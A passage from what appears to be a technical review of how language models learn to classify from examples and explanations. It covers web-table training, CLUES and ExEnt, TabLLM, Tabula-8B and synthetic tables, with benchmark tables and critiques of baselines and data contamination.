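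Two further experiments in the appendix of the UnpredicTable paper support the same conclusion, because layout could contribute little in either. The first used CrossFit's random split, where the prompts contain no solved examples. Training on table tasks raised the average score by 1.1 points, against 2.4 for CrossFit's own training data. All of the gain from tables came from three datasets, and 13 of the 20 scores fell. The second used FLEX and its UniFew model, which could already produce answers in the required format. Tables added 1.4 points, while FLEX's own training data added 8.6. The gap was widest on inference: on SNLI, tables raised the score only from 55.8 to 56.5, while FLEX's data raised it to 80.9. The overlap between FLEX's training and test tasks favours the curated data, but the result also shows that a model can learn something from curated data that it does not learn from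 tables.

In MetaICL's diversity ablation, training on thirteen varied datasets beat training on thirteen similar ones by nearly seven points. This can be reconciled with the results above if variety of answers matters and variety of subject does not. MetaICL's similar datasets had only short, fixed lists of labels and none of the multiple-choice questions that appeared in its tests. The tables from Google's support site are narrow in subject, but they have different columns and their answers range from a few words to several sentences, so a model trained on them would see many more kinds of answer.

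An experiment could test this by varying subject and answer type separately, with the same number of tasks and examples in every condition. A second experiment could train on the same tables with the answers shuffled among the rows, which would keep the layout and style but break the link between question and answer. Whether the gain remained would show whether the model had been learning the format or using the examples. Chan and colleagues did not run either experiment.

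### Later work on small and narrow training sets

Variety proved essential in experiments that trained small transformers from scratch, like those of Goddard and colleagues. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same change to a general solution in line fitting and in a puzzle about drawing balls from urns. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) found that models trained on more varied tasks learned new ones better from examples. But GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of varied text before it was trained on tables, and variety may matter much less for bringing out an ability that a model already has than for creating it.

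Studies of instruction following also found that some narrow training data worked and some did not, as with the tables. Hewitt and co-authors trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on one narrow kind of data at a time, and compared its replies to general requests with those of the same model after ordinary instruction training on about 1,000 varied examples. An automatic judge preferred the replies of the model without either kind of training 2.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The figure was 23.7 per cent after training on 1,000 school maths problems and 22.9 per cent after training on 571 poems. After training on chess games it was 2.1 per cent, and the model answered almost everything with chess moves.

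Such training may make only a very simple change to the model. Without training the model, Hewitt's group adjusted Llama 2's word probabilities with three hand-written rules. These made the model likelier to stop as a reply grew longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular words. The adjusted model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, about as many as the model trained on the best narrow training set. These results are for open-ended replies and may not carry over to choosing a label. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) also obtained instruction following from data without instructions. The effect remained unexplained after a check for hidden instructions in the data.

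Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on just one problem. In each of 140 steps, they sampled 2,048 attempts from the model, about 287,000 in total, and adjusted its weights to make the correct attempts more likely. They then tested it on exam questions in mathematics, the sciences and other subjects.

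| Training or prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.4 |
| One solved maths problem in the prompt, no training (best of seven) | 19.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the MATH dataset | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on one maths problem (best of seven) | 29.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on one synthetic problem | 30.8 |

*Per cent, Qwen2.5-7B, 2026.*

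The synthetic problem combined genetics, chemistry and physics by asking how many photons would break the bonds in a piece of DNA. Most of the non-maths questions are multiple choice, often with about ten options, so the base model's 6.4 per cent is worse than guessing. Much of the gain must therefore come from getting the model to produce an answer in a usable form. That also explains why one solved problem in the prompt worked as well as training on the whole MATH dataset. The choice of problem also mattered, as the geometry problem gave only 23.8. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) had earlier reached a similar result in mathematics and concluded that the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

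The most direct test of that idea is by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They froze the model and trained a single vector b for each layer ℓ, which they added to the layer's output h for every input x:

$$h_\ell(x) \rightarrow h_\ell(x) + b_\ell.$$

The vector is the same for a favourable review and a hostile one, so any difference between the two answers must come from the frozen model. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, adding such vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, while LoRA reached 74.5 with about 200 times as many trained parameters. The open model OLMo 2 had the ability to classify text very early in pretraining. After only 9 billion of nearly 4 trillion tokens, the added vectors raised its accuracy on three classification datasets from 57 to 86 per cent.

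Fine-tuning can still add something new, since the same kind of vector learned arbitrary lookup tables, which the base model could not have known, as well as LoRA did. Gröger and colleagues trained and tested on the same task each time, so they did not test transfer to unseen tasks. They found that examples in the prompt work differently from fine-tuning, causing changes inside the model that depend more on the input. Their result explains why a small change to the model can be enough, but not why training on software tables produces a better one than training on Yahoo Answers.

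Training a model for one format can also make it worse at another. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled the effect of instruction training back towards the base model. Across several model families and sizes, this improved scores on classic language tasks with examples in the prompt, but the models lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

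## CLUES: learning to classify table rows from written explanations

The models trained on web tables worked from solved rows in the prompt. People can often classify rows without solved examples if they are told what separates the classes, for instance that "a mushroom is poisonous if it has pungent odor". *CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) tested whether a language model can learn to do this by training on other tables that come with explanations. T0's prompts described the task, whereas these explanations give part of the rule for solving it. The best method scored 18 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model without explanations. But scores published later suggest that on the larger test tables it did worse than always choosing the most common class.

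Before CLUES, Hancock, Varma and colleagues (2018) found in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* that users could build classifiers for three individual tasks 5 to 100 times faster by writing explanations than by labelling examples. CLUES instead tests transfer to tasks absent from training.

### The tables and their explanations

CLUES has 36 real tasks and 144 synthetic ones. Of the real tasks, 18 come from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, 7 from the data-science site Kaggle, and 11 from Wikipedia tables. They include spotting forged banknotes, diagnosing liver disease, and predicting which airline passengers bought travel insurance. People struggled to explain tables with more than five or six columns, so Menon and colleagues cut most tables to the five columns that were most informative about the label. Choosing those columns requires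 labels, which someone with a truly new task would not have.

Crowd workers acting as teachers saw 15 or 16 labelled rows of a task and wrote at least two explanations. Three students per teacher then classified new rows using only that teacher's explanations. Teachers got 64 per cent of their test rows right and students 55 per cent, so many explanations were of limited use even to people. Some explanations contradict each other. In the travel-insurance task, one teacher wrote that most passengers who had never been abroad do not take insurance, while another wrote that they are more likely to have taken it.

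For the synthetic tasks, a program fills the columns with random values and labels each row with an IF–THEN rule. A template turns the rule into a sentence such as "If number of hands equal to 2, then foo". Many of the labels are invented words, so the model cannot know them from pretraining. The tasks come in 48 types, which differ in the number of labels and in whether the rule contains negation, AND/OR, or a word such as "usually".

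Menon and colleagues trained on 20 real tasks and held out 16, all on different questions. For the synthetic tasks, they trained on 96 about invented birds, invented animals and rainfall, and tested on 48 about sports leagues and financial bonds. They serialised every row into text by writing each column name next to its value, as in "odor | pungent", with a separator marker between the pairs.

### Why adding the explanations to the input failed

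The base model was RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters. It turned the row and each label into vectors, then predicted the label whose vector best matched the row's. This allows any number of labels, including ones the model has never seen. One version received only the row, while another also received all of the task's explanations, joined into one text. After training on the seen tasks, the version with explanations did no better on the held-out tasks than the version without them.

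A likely reason is that the model could do well in training without using the explanations. Every row of the mushroom task comes with the same explanations, so they help distinguish one mushroom from another only if the model compares them with the row. It is more direct to learn from the labelled rows that pungent mushrooms are poisonous, but that knowledge doesn't help the model classify banknotes. The label words provided a similar shortcut in MetaICL's training. Menon and colleagues did not test whether this is why the model made little use of the explanations.

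### How ExEnt scores a row

Their own method, ExEnt, makes the comparison unavoidable. It starts from a RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI, the large inference dataset, and treats classification as a series of inference problems:

1. Pair the row with one explanation. The model gives three scores, for the explanation being entailed by the row (e), contradicted by it (c) or neither (n).
2. Turn these into scores for the labels. If the explanation points to a label, that label receives e, the other labels share c equally, and all labels share n. If the explanation rules the label out ("then not poisonous"), e and c swap places.
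3. Repeat for every explanation, average the label scores and convert the averages into probabilities.

This example uses a mushroom from the benchmark with a pungent odour and a smooth stalk. The explanations are lightly adapted, and the scores are invented.

| Explanation | e | c | n | Poisonous | Edible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms with pungent odours are poisonous | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 | −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
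| Usually edible if the stalk is smooth | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| Average | | | | 1.65 | 0.65 |

The averages differ by 1.0, which gives "poisonous" a probability of e^1.0 / (1 + e^1.0), or 73 per cent (here e is the mathematical constant). With two labels, n adds the same amount to both and cancels, so each explanation simply casts a vote of size e − c:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{poisonous})}{P(\text{edible})} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma_j\,(e_j - c_j),$$

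where m is the number of explanations and σ is +1 for an explanation that favours "poisonous" and −1 for one that favours "edible".

ExEnt did 18 per cent better than the RoBERTa baselines on the held-out real tasks and 11 per cent better on the synthetic ones. Training on synthetic tasks before the real ones raised the gain on real tasks to as much as 39 per cent over RoBERTa without explanations. When Menon and colleagues shuffled the column names in the synthetic test rows, accuracy was 41.6 per cent, about the same as guessing (42.2), so ExEnt does match the columns to the explanations.

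However, ExEnt differs from the RoBERTa baseline in several ways. It benefited from training on MNLI, and for the real tasks Menon and colleagues marked by hand which label each explanation concerned and whether it was negated. The baseline did not get the same help in any experiment, so the 18 per cent gain is not due only to scoring explanations one at a time.

### Comparison with a majority guess and with people

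*LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022), the successor to ExEnt, reports 61.9 per cent accuracy for its best model on the 16 held-out real tasks, a relative improvement of 12.7 per cent over ExEnt. That puts ExEnt at about 55 per cent and, if ExEnt's 18 per cent relative lead over the RoBERTa baselines held in the same runs, the baselines at about 47 per cent. People reached about 70 per cent. They had only the best teacher's explanations but saw many rows of a task, which could have helped them refine their idea of the rule.

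Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used only six of the 16 tasks because the other ten have fewer than ten test rows each. ExEnt does badly on those six.

| Held-out task | Commonest class | ExEnt | T0, 3 billion | Flan-T5, 11 billion | ExEnt fine-tuned on 32 rows |
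|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | 55.3 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe results | 67.7 | 32.8 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| Car acceptability | 71.7 | 10.7 | 71.7 | 26.6 | 69.4 |
| Contraceptive choice | 43.4 | 42.7 | 23.9 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Liver disease | 67.8 | 48.7 | 33.0 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Travel insurance | 65.8 | 31.9 | 65.8 | 71.9 | 62.5 |
| **Average** | **62.0** | **35.6** | **51.1** | **44.1** | **59.5** |

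*Accuracy in per cent, 2023. T0 and Flan-T5 answered once per explanation and took a majority vote. The class shares are inferred from the scores: on tic-tac-toe, for example, some models scored exactly 67.7 and others exactly 32.3, as they would by giving every row the same answer.*

ExEnt scored below the baseline of always guessing the most common class on all six tasks, and its average is lower than the 43 per cent expected from random guessing. Even after fine-tuning on 32 labelled rows of the new task, it did not beat the majority baseline on any task. T0's average looks better mainly because it seems to have given nearly every row the more common answer on three tasks. The majority baseline is demanding for a zero-shot model, which has no information about which class is more common, but a classifier that cannot beat it is of little practical use.

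If the two studies' versions of ExEnt are comparable, the ten smallest tasks must average about 66 per cent for the overall figure to be 55 per cent. Most of these tasks come from Wikipedia tables with around five rows, and Menon and colleagues wrote the explanations for them themselves. Much of ExEnt's apparent success may therefore come from a few dozen rows with unusually good explanations.

Averaging good and bad explanations also lowers accuracy. On travel insurance, ExEnt scored 77.1 per cent when it used only the explanation that most passengers who have not been abroad do not take insurance, but 31.9 when it used all 31 explanations. Teachers could hardly have known that buyers are a minority, because the sample of rows shown in the CLUES paper contains eight buyers and eight non-buyers. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues tried to fix the averaging with TALC, a method that estimates each explanation's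 reliability from how often it agrees with the others on unlabelled rows. It raised the six-task average only from 35.6 to 38.9. When they reversed the three best explanations for each task, accuracy fell to 31.5, although on car acceptability it rose from 16.5 to 21.4.

### "Usually", "not" and nested conditions

About 52 per cent of the real explanations contain a quantifier, a word such as "usually" or "most", and 16 per cent contain a negation. To measure their effect, Menon and colleagues built 100 synthetic tasks of each of the 48 types and trained a separate ExEnt on each type. With quantifiers in the explanations, ExEnt did no better than RoBERTa without explanations. Negations reduced ExEnt's gain over RoBERTa, as did conditions joined by AND or OR.

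Part of the loss from quantifiers comes from the tasks themselves. The program that labels the rows follows each rule only with the probability assigned to its quantifier. These probabilities come from *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018): 0.95 for "always", 0.70 for "usually", 0.50 for "often", 0.30 for "sometimes" and "frequently", and 0.05 for "never". In a two-label task with one "usually" rule, even a model that understands the rule perfectly can therefore reach only about 70 per cent accuracy. With "often", the two labels are equally likely. The value for "frequently" also differs from what most people mean by the word, since a row that meets a "frequently poisonous" rule is edible 70 per cent of the time.

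ExEnt's formula also has no term for the strength of a quantifier. LaSQuE adds one by mixing e and c according to the quantifier's probability p, so the label that the explanation favours receives

$$p\,e + (1-p)\,c + \frac{n}{|L|},$$

where |L| is the number of labels, and the others receive the same expression with e and c exchanged. With two labels, this multiplies the explanation's vote by 2p − 1. "Always" keeps 90 per cent of the vote, "usually" 40 per cent and "often" none, while "never" reverses it. In the mushroom example, the vote for "edible" shrinks from 2.0 to 0.8, and the probability of "poisonous" rises from 73 to 83 per cent.

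Ghosh and colleagues tried three ways of setting p. On the synthetic tasks, learning the values from labels alone gained 2 points over ExEnt, starting from the 2018 values gained 5.0, and supplying only the order of the words (for instance, that "likely" is stronger than "often") gained 5.2. The model could not learn an interpretable order by itself.

Missing a "not" in an explanation reverses its vote, whereas misreading a quantifier only makes the vote too strong or too weak. After Ghosh and colleagues fixed the quantifier values, training on explanations without negation before harder ones raised accuracy on the hardest negated tasks by 17 points. A similar progression for nested conditions raised accuracy much less. A rule such as "if A and (B or C)" puts all the logic in one explanation, so a single entailment score has to capture it, and MNLI's ordinary sentences probably offer little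 practice with such rules. Han, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Classification by Logical Reasoning on Natural Language Explanations*, apply logical reasoning to the explanation instead.

Some of these problems persist in newer models. Most of the models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) translated consistently between probability words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance, and translations of "possible" varied the most. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix instead of the word "not". It also cites a 2023 finding that larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had instruction training. Complicated sentences may matter less now. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), five models applying regulations responded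 more to a rule when its sentences had a deeper grammatical structure (a correlation of 0.57), and exception clauses made no significant difference. This result is suggestive, and it measures whether a rule affects the answer, not whether the answer is right.

### Few tasks, a small model or an unfamiliar format

CLUES had 20 real training tasks, while T0 had 39 training datasets. The CLUES model was also about a ninetieth the size of T0, and it classified table rows instead of prose. Any of these differences could explain its weaker transfer. Size is an obvious candidate because instruction tuning made FLAN's smaller models worse on unseen tasks.

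The evidence is strongest that the number of training tasks matters. LaSQuE did not beat the baselines when it trained only on the real tasks, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to the small number of explanations. Pretraining on synthetic tasks made it 6.7 per cent better than ExEnt, and moving from two-label to many-label real tasks brought the 12.7 per cent gain. But synthetic pretraining had already improved ExEnt by up to 18 per cent (1.39 / 1.18), so it is doubtful that LaSQuE's other improvements added much on the real tasks.

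Synthetic tasks also differ in kind from real ones, which makes the effect of the task pool hard to isolate. Many share the same columns and labels but follow different rules, so a model cannot predict the label from the row alone and has to use the explanation. They also give the model more practice with the row format.

Model size alone did not solve the problem. T0, with 3 billion parameters, scored 49.2 per cent on the 16 held-out tasks without explanations and 52.6 per cent with them, well below LaSQuE, which has 125 million parameters. But T0 had not been trained on CLUES's tables, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training. Later researchers did fine-tune T0 on tables, but they used labelled rows from the table they wanted to classify.

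The row format seems less of an obstacle than one might expect. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) gave several models the same serialised rows with four solved examples. Alpaca, which was trained on general instructions and no tables, reached 92.2 per cent of the mean accuracy of a model trained specifically on tables. This could mean that models mostly need practice in following task descriptions, but these prompts, unlike those in CLUES, contained solved rows.

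One could separate the causes by training models of several sizes on the same CLUES tasks, varying the number of tasks, and writing the rows both as column–value pairs and as ordinary sentences. Neither CLUES nor LaSQuE includes such an experiment.

### Written rules and newer models

Flan-T5, from 2022, seems to be the largest model with published scores on CLUES. The closest later benchmark is TABLET, which has 20 table datasets with written instructions of varying detail. Slack and Singh (2023) found in *TABLET* that instructions raised zero-shot F1 by an average of 44 per cent for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 13 per cent for ChatGPT, but that models often ignored them. In *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), a large model writes explanations that help a small one classify rows from a few examples.

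A high score from a current model on CLUES could also reflect UCI tables in its pretraining text. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes a test that avoids this by using invented material, such as fictional legal systems and rules for made-up games, which a model can learn only from the prompt. The test has 1,899 expert-written tasks, but they require much more than choosing a label.

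## TabLLM and Tabula-8B: classifying table rows with a language model

CLUES paired each table with written rules. Most tables come without rules, but their column names and values are words, and a language model may have learned what those words tend to imply. For instance, it may predict that a person with a doctorate probably has a high income without seeing any labelled rows. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia et al., 2023) measured how much this helps, using T0. On one table, T0 with no labelled rows matched a good conventional method trained on about a hundred, but on two others its prior knowledge was almost no help. Later groups trained language models on millions of tables, some from the web and some generated by a program. Language models still tend to do best when there are only a handful of labelled rows and the columns have meaningful names. From a few dozen rows on, small models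 built for tables do better.

### Writing a row as text

Hegselmann and colleagues turn each cell into a short sentence and add a question. A row about an invented person becomes:

> The age is 35. The occupation is carpenter. The work hours per week is 48. Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars per year? Yes or no?

TabLLM uses T0++, the 11-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on 55 datasets, none of which asks for the classification of table rows. If there are labelled rows, TabLLM first fine-tunes the model on them with T-Few, using its usual settings. The model gives probabilities to "Yes" and "No", which are rescaled to add up to one. Hegselmann and colleagues edited some of the wording by hand, replacing codes such as "hours_per_week" with readable names, and "private" with "private sector employee".

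TabLLM compared several ways of serialising a row. The simplest were a bare list of column names and values and the sentences above. It also tested natural prose written by three language models, in the hope that this would look more like T0's training text. The prose mostly did worse. On the Income table with no labelled rows, the sentences gave an AUC of 0.84, the list 0.79, GPT-3's prose 0.75 and T0's own prose 0.65. The models left out some columns and invented others. In one description, GPT-3 added that the car was a good choice, which is close to giving the answer. With eight labelled rows, the list and the sentences did about equally well.

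### Results on nine public tables

The main baselines were XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and TabPFN, a small neural network made for tables. Both need labelled rows, so neither has a zero-shot result.

| Table and question | TabLLM, no labels | TabLLM, 8 rows | TabPFN, 8 rows | TabLLM, 64 rows | XGBoost, 64 rows | TabPFN, 64 rows |
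|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: over $50,000 a year? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Car: which of four ratings? | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes: does the patient have it? | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Bank: will the customer open a term deposit? | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Blood: will the donor return? | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
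| California: house prices above the median? | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Jungle: will White win this board game? | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Heart: coronary artery disease? | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Credit-g: good credit risk? | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.71** | **0.69** | **0.78** | **0.80** | **0.83** |

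*AUC, averaged over five random draws of the labelled rows, 2023.*

T0 scored 0.84 on Income with no labels. TabPFN needed 128 labelled rows to match that score, and training T0 on up to 64 labelled rows did not improve it. Income and Car are about everyday matters, and their values are mostly words. On Heart and Credit-g, T0 scored near 0.5, no better than guessing. Hegselmann and colleagues suspect that T0 did poorly on Heart because every patient in it was already a candidate for a heart procedure, so the usual warning signs were less useful for telling patients apart. Training on four labelled rows raised the scores to 0.76 on Heart and 0.69 on Credit-g.

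On Bank, the first 32 labelled rows barely raised TabLLM's score, from 0.63 to 0.64, while XGBoost reached 0.76. At 64 rows, TabLLM scored 0.69 and XGBoost 0.83. These results don't fit the TabLLM paper's summary that the method at least matched tree-based methods with up to 256 rows on every table except California and Jungle.

Tree models are also a weak baseline at the smallest sizes. With four rows, XGBoost scored exactly 0.50 on all nine tables, meaning it had learned nothing. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, is a better baseline. Its average published score was lower than TabLLM's at four rows (0.60 against 0.69), about the same at 16 (0.74 against 0.73) and higher at 64 (0.82 against 0.78). TabLLM's knowledge of the columns was worth about a dozen labelled rows on a typical table, and many more on Income.

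### Shuffled names and shuffled values

To see what the model relied on, Hegselmann and colleagues altered the rows in three ways. They removed the column names, attached each name to the wrong column, or swapped the values within each column by a fixed rule, so that every "Doctorate" might become "Preschool". For numbers, they used ten ranges of values and swapped the ranges with one another.

| Table, no labelled rows | Intact list | Values only | Names shuffled | Values shuffled |
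|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Car | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Heart | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Credit-g | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Average of eight tables (without Jungle) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

*AUC, T0 with rows written as lists, 2023.*

T0 treated the false values as true and so ranked most high earners below most low earners, for an AUC of 0.26. A model that ignored the values would have scored about 0.5. On Car, by contrast, the values mean little without their column names, since "high" could describe the price or the safety rating, and removing the names eliminated the whole gain. On Credit-g, however, removing the names raised the score from 0.53 to 0.66, so they seem to have misled the model.

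The effect of shuffling shrinks as T-Few trains on more labelled rows. With 64 rows, the Car score was 0.94 with shuffled names and 0.95 with the right ones, but only 0.78 with shuffled values. With 512 rows, T-Few had learned the table afresh, and all the versions reached at least 0.99.

Hegselmann and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to T0's zero-shot answers on Income to find which columns drove them. Capital gains and higher degrees pushed the answer towards "Yes", and unpaid work and farming pushed it towards "No". A regression trained on the real labels gave similar weights, except that a master's degree ranked above a doctorate for T0 and below it in the real data. Exact numbers seem to have mattered less. Because the census data behind Income dates from 1994, they tried multiplying the dollar amounts in the rows, the question or both by 1.79 to allow for inflation. Accuracy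 stayed at 80 per cent in every case.

### The missing base model

As with T-Few, none of these runs isolates the effect of T0's multi-task training, because Hegselmann and colleagues ran T0 and GPT-3 but not T0's base model, T5+LM. With no labels, GPT-3 did about as well as T0 despite having sixteen times as many parameters, but the version they used was also instruction-trained. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 0.76 on Income against 0.84 for the larger one, but that comparison varies model size, not multi-task training. Multi-task training probably accounts for a good part of T0's zero-shot performance, since T5+LM was close to guessing on T0's own held-out tasks.

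A language model may also have seen these public tables before. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word, including all of Iris and Wine. Gorla and Puduppully report in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* that accuracy dropped by 6 points when Bordt's team altered tables enough that the models could no longer rely on memory. Having seen a table before inflates the language model's score but not XGBoost's, which biases the comparison between them.

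Memory can't explain all of TabLLM's results, because Hegselmann and colleagues also tested it on private records from a US health insurer. With no labelled rows, T0 scored 0.70 at predicting which patients over 70 would die, 0.67 for surgery and 0.71 for admission to hospital. Part of that performance needs no medical knowledge, since in a separate test age, sex and race alone gave 0.59, 0.57 and 0.65, and adding each patient's most frequent conditions raised the scores to 0.67, 0.66 and 0.69. But T0 gave the most weight to conditions such as atrial fibrillation, and patients with that condition died at 2.7 times the rate of others. Logistic regression overtook T0 at between 16 and 256 labelled patients, depending on the question.

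### Tabula-8B: four million tables from the web

TabLLM used a model trained on text tasks, whereas Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, trained one on tables, and on far more of them than the web-table tasks used with GPT-2. They started with TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from web pages and GitHub. Most of it was unsuitable, such as system logs and misread PDFs. Filtering for language, missing data, personal information and computer code left about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows, which they named T4.

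A program picks the column to predict in each table, because 4 million tables are too many to label by hand. It excludes columns with only one value, columns whose names are numbers, and text columns in which every value is different, then selects one of the rest at random. Each training example gives the chosen column's name and possible values, the rest of the row in sentences like TabLLM's, and a question about the row's value in that column. Gardner and colleagues trained all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer correctly.

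Tabula-8B trains on several rows of a table at once and can attend to earlier rows of that table but not to rows of other tables. Every row after the first therefore trains it to learn from solved examples, as in MetaICL. When Gardner and colleagues blocked attention to earlier rows in a shorter training run, solved rows in the test prompt stopped helping, and long prompts made the model worse. Filtering the training tables mattered less than they had expected. With fewer than 16 solved rows in the prompt, a model trained on almost unfiltered tables did just as well.

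The evaluation of Tabula-8B covered 329 public tables from five benchmarks, with up to 128 test rows from each. Where the answer was a number, such as a price, the range was cut into quarters and the model had to name the right quarter. The model wrote its answer as free text, and only an exact match counted as correct. With no solved rows as examples, Tabula-8B was 17 percentage points more accurate than random guessing. With 1 to 32 solved rows, it beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. On one benchmark it needed one solved row to reach 60 per cent accuracy, while XGBoost and TabPFN needed 16.

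Without solved rows, Tabula-8B scored 50 points higher than its base model, Llama 3. Much of that gap came from the answer format, since Llama 3 scored below random guessing and improved sharply when given just one solved row. When both models were given solved rows, Tabula-8B was still 10 to 20 points ahead.

Tabula-8B depended on column names less than TabLLM did. Replacing them with "X1", "X2" and so on lowered its score by 3 to 5 points with 16 labeled rows and did not lower it with 32. Its lead over XGBoost was smaller on benchmarks with uninformative column names. The comparison stops at around 32 rows because Tabula-8B can process only 8,192 tokens at once, and wide tables reach that limit quickly.

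### Is the gain real?

The test tables are at best held-out datasets. Hardly any of their questions were of a new kind, because the training columns came from millions of tables on a wide range of subjects. Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the test tables themselves were in T4. Matching column names flagged up to a third of them, probably including some false alarms. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the unflagged tables, so the researchers concluded that overlap had not inflated the results.

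Gorla and Puduppully retested the model on 165 of the 329 tables and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their simplest check compared its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. On a table of stroke patients, Tabula-8B was 94.9 per cent accurate, the same as always answering "no stroke". It showed no gain over this baseline on 65 of the 165 tables. The median gain was 2.5 points on yes/no questions and slightly negative on questions with more categories. It was 32.6 points on tables where the answer was a number grouped into quartiles, and these tables accounted for most of the average gain.

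They also trained a second copy of Llama 3 on general instructions without any tables, a comparison that TabLLM lacked. This is the Alpaca model from the discussion of CLUES, which came close to Tabula-8B's accuracy.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | Points above the commonest answer | Tables with no gain over the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.7 | −9.4 | 75.6% |
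| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 58.6 | +1.6 | 60.5% |
| Trained on tables (Tabula-8B) | 63.5 | +6.5 | 50.4% |

*Accuracy in per cent on 119 tables with category labels, four solved rows in the prompt, 2026.*

About two-thirds of Tabula-8B's gain over the base model appears without any training on tables. A large part of that two-thirds probably comes from learning to reply in the expected form, since the models wrote free-form answers here too, and the base model scored well below what it would have by always giving the same answer.

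(The paper also faults TabLLM for not comparing its scores with the commonest answer. The criticism doesn't really apply there, because TabLLM reports AUC, and a constant answer gets 0.5 on that measure however lopsided the table is.)

Then Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the test tables with the highest scores, and found traces of eight of the top ten. T4 contained all 753 rows of a table on women's employment, with the answers. Bitcoin prices that the model had to predict appeared in up to four places. For another table, the model was given the date on which someone had exercised and had to predict the day of the week. None of that table's rows were in T4, so a search for matching rows would have found nothing, but 844 unrelated records contained one of its dates next to the right weekday.

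This doesn't quite prove their conclusion that the model had seen the answers. Tabula-8B was trained on about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, so a table that occurs once in T4 had less than a one-in-ten chance of being used. Widely copied data such as share prices is much more likely to have been included. That fits their breakdown of the tables with numbers cut into quarters. They gave Alpaca some practice in that format and compared it with Tabula-8B on 26 such tables. Tabula-8B was 17.9 points ahead on the 12 about shares and finance and level with Alpaca on the other 14.

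The two checks can both be right, because a few leaked tables can produce very high individual scores but hardly change an average over hundreds. The weak baselines inflated Tabula-8B's apparent advantage more than the leaks did. When Gorla and Puduppully dropped the five contaminated tables with category labels, the share of the gain due to general instruction training rose only from 69 to 73 per cent.

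### MachineLearningLM: tables that mean nothing

A table that a program has just made up can't have leaked from anywhere. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, generated 3 million of them. For each table, the program draws a random network of variables and computes each variable from the ones that feed into it:

$$x_v = f_v(x_{\text{parents}(v)}) + \varepsilon_v,$$

where f is a randomly chosen function and ε is random noise. Some of the variables become columns. The program cuts another one into 2 to 10 ranges, shuffles their numbering, and uses them as the classes. These tables have no subject and no column names, so the only way to do well is to find the pattern in the solved rows.

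A prompt holds up to 1,024 labeled rows and 50 to classify. To save space, Dong and colleagues write every number as a whole number from 0 to 999. A value z standard deviations above its column's average becomes 120z + 500, rounded. In a column of ages with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a 65-year-old has z = 1.5 and becomes 680. This also avoids a known weakness with decimals, where a model may think 1.11 is larger than 1.9 because 11 is larger than 9.

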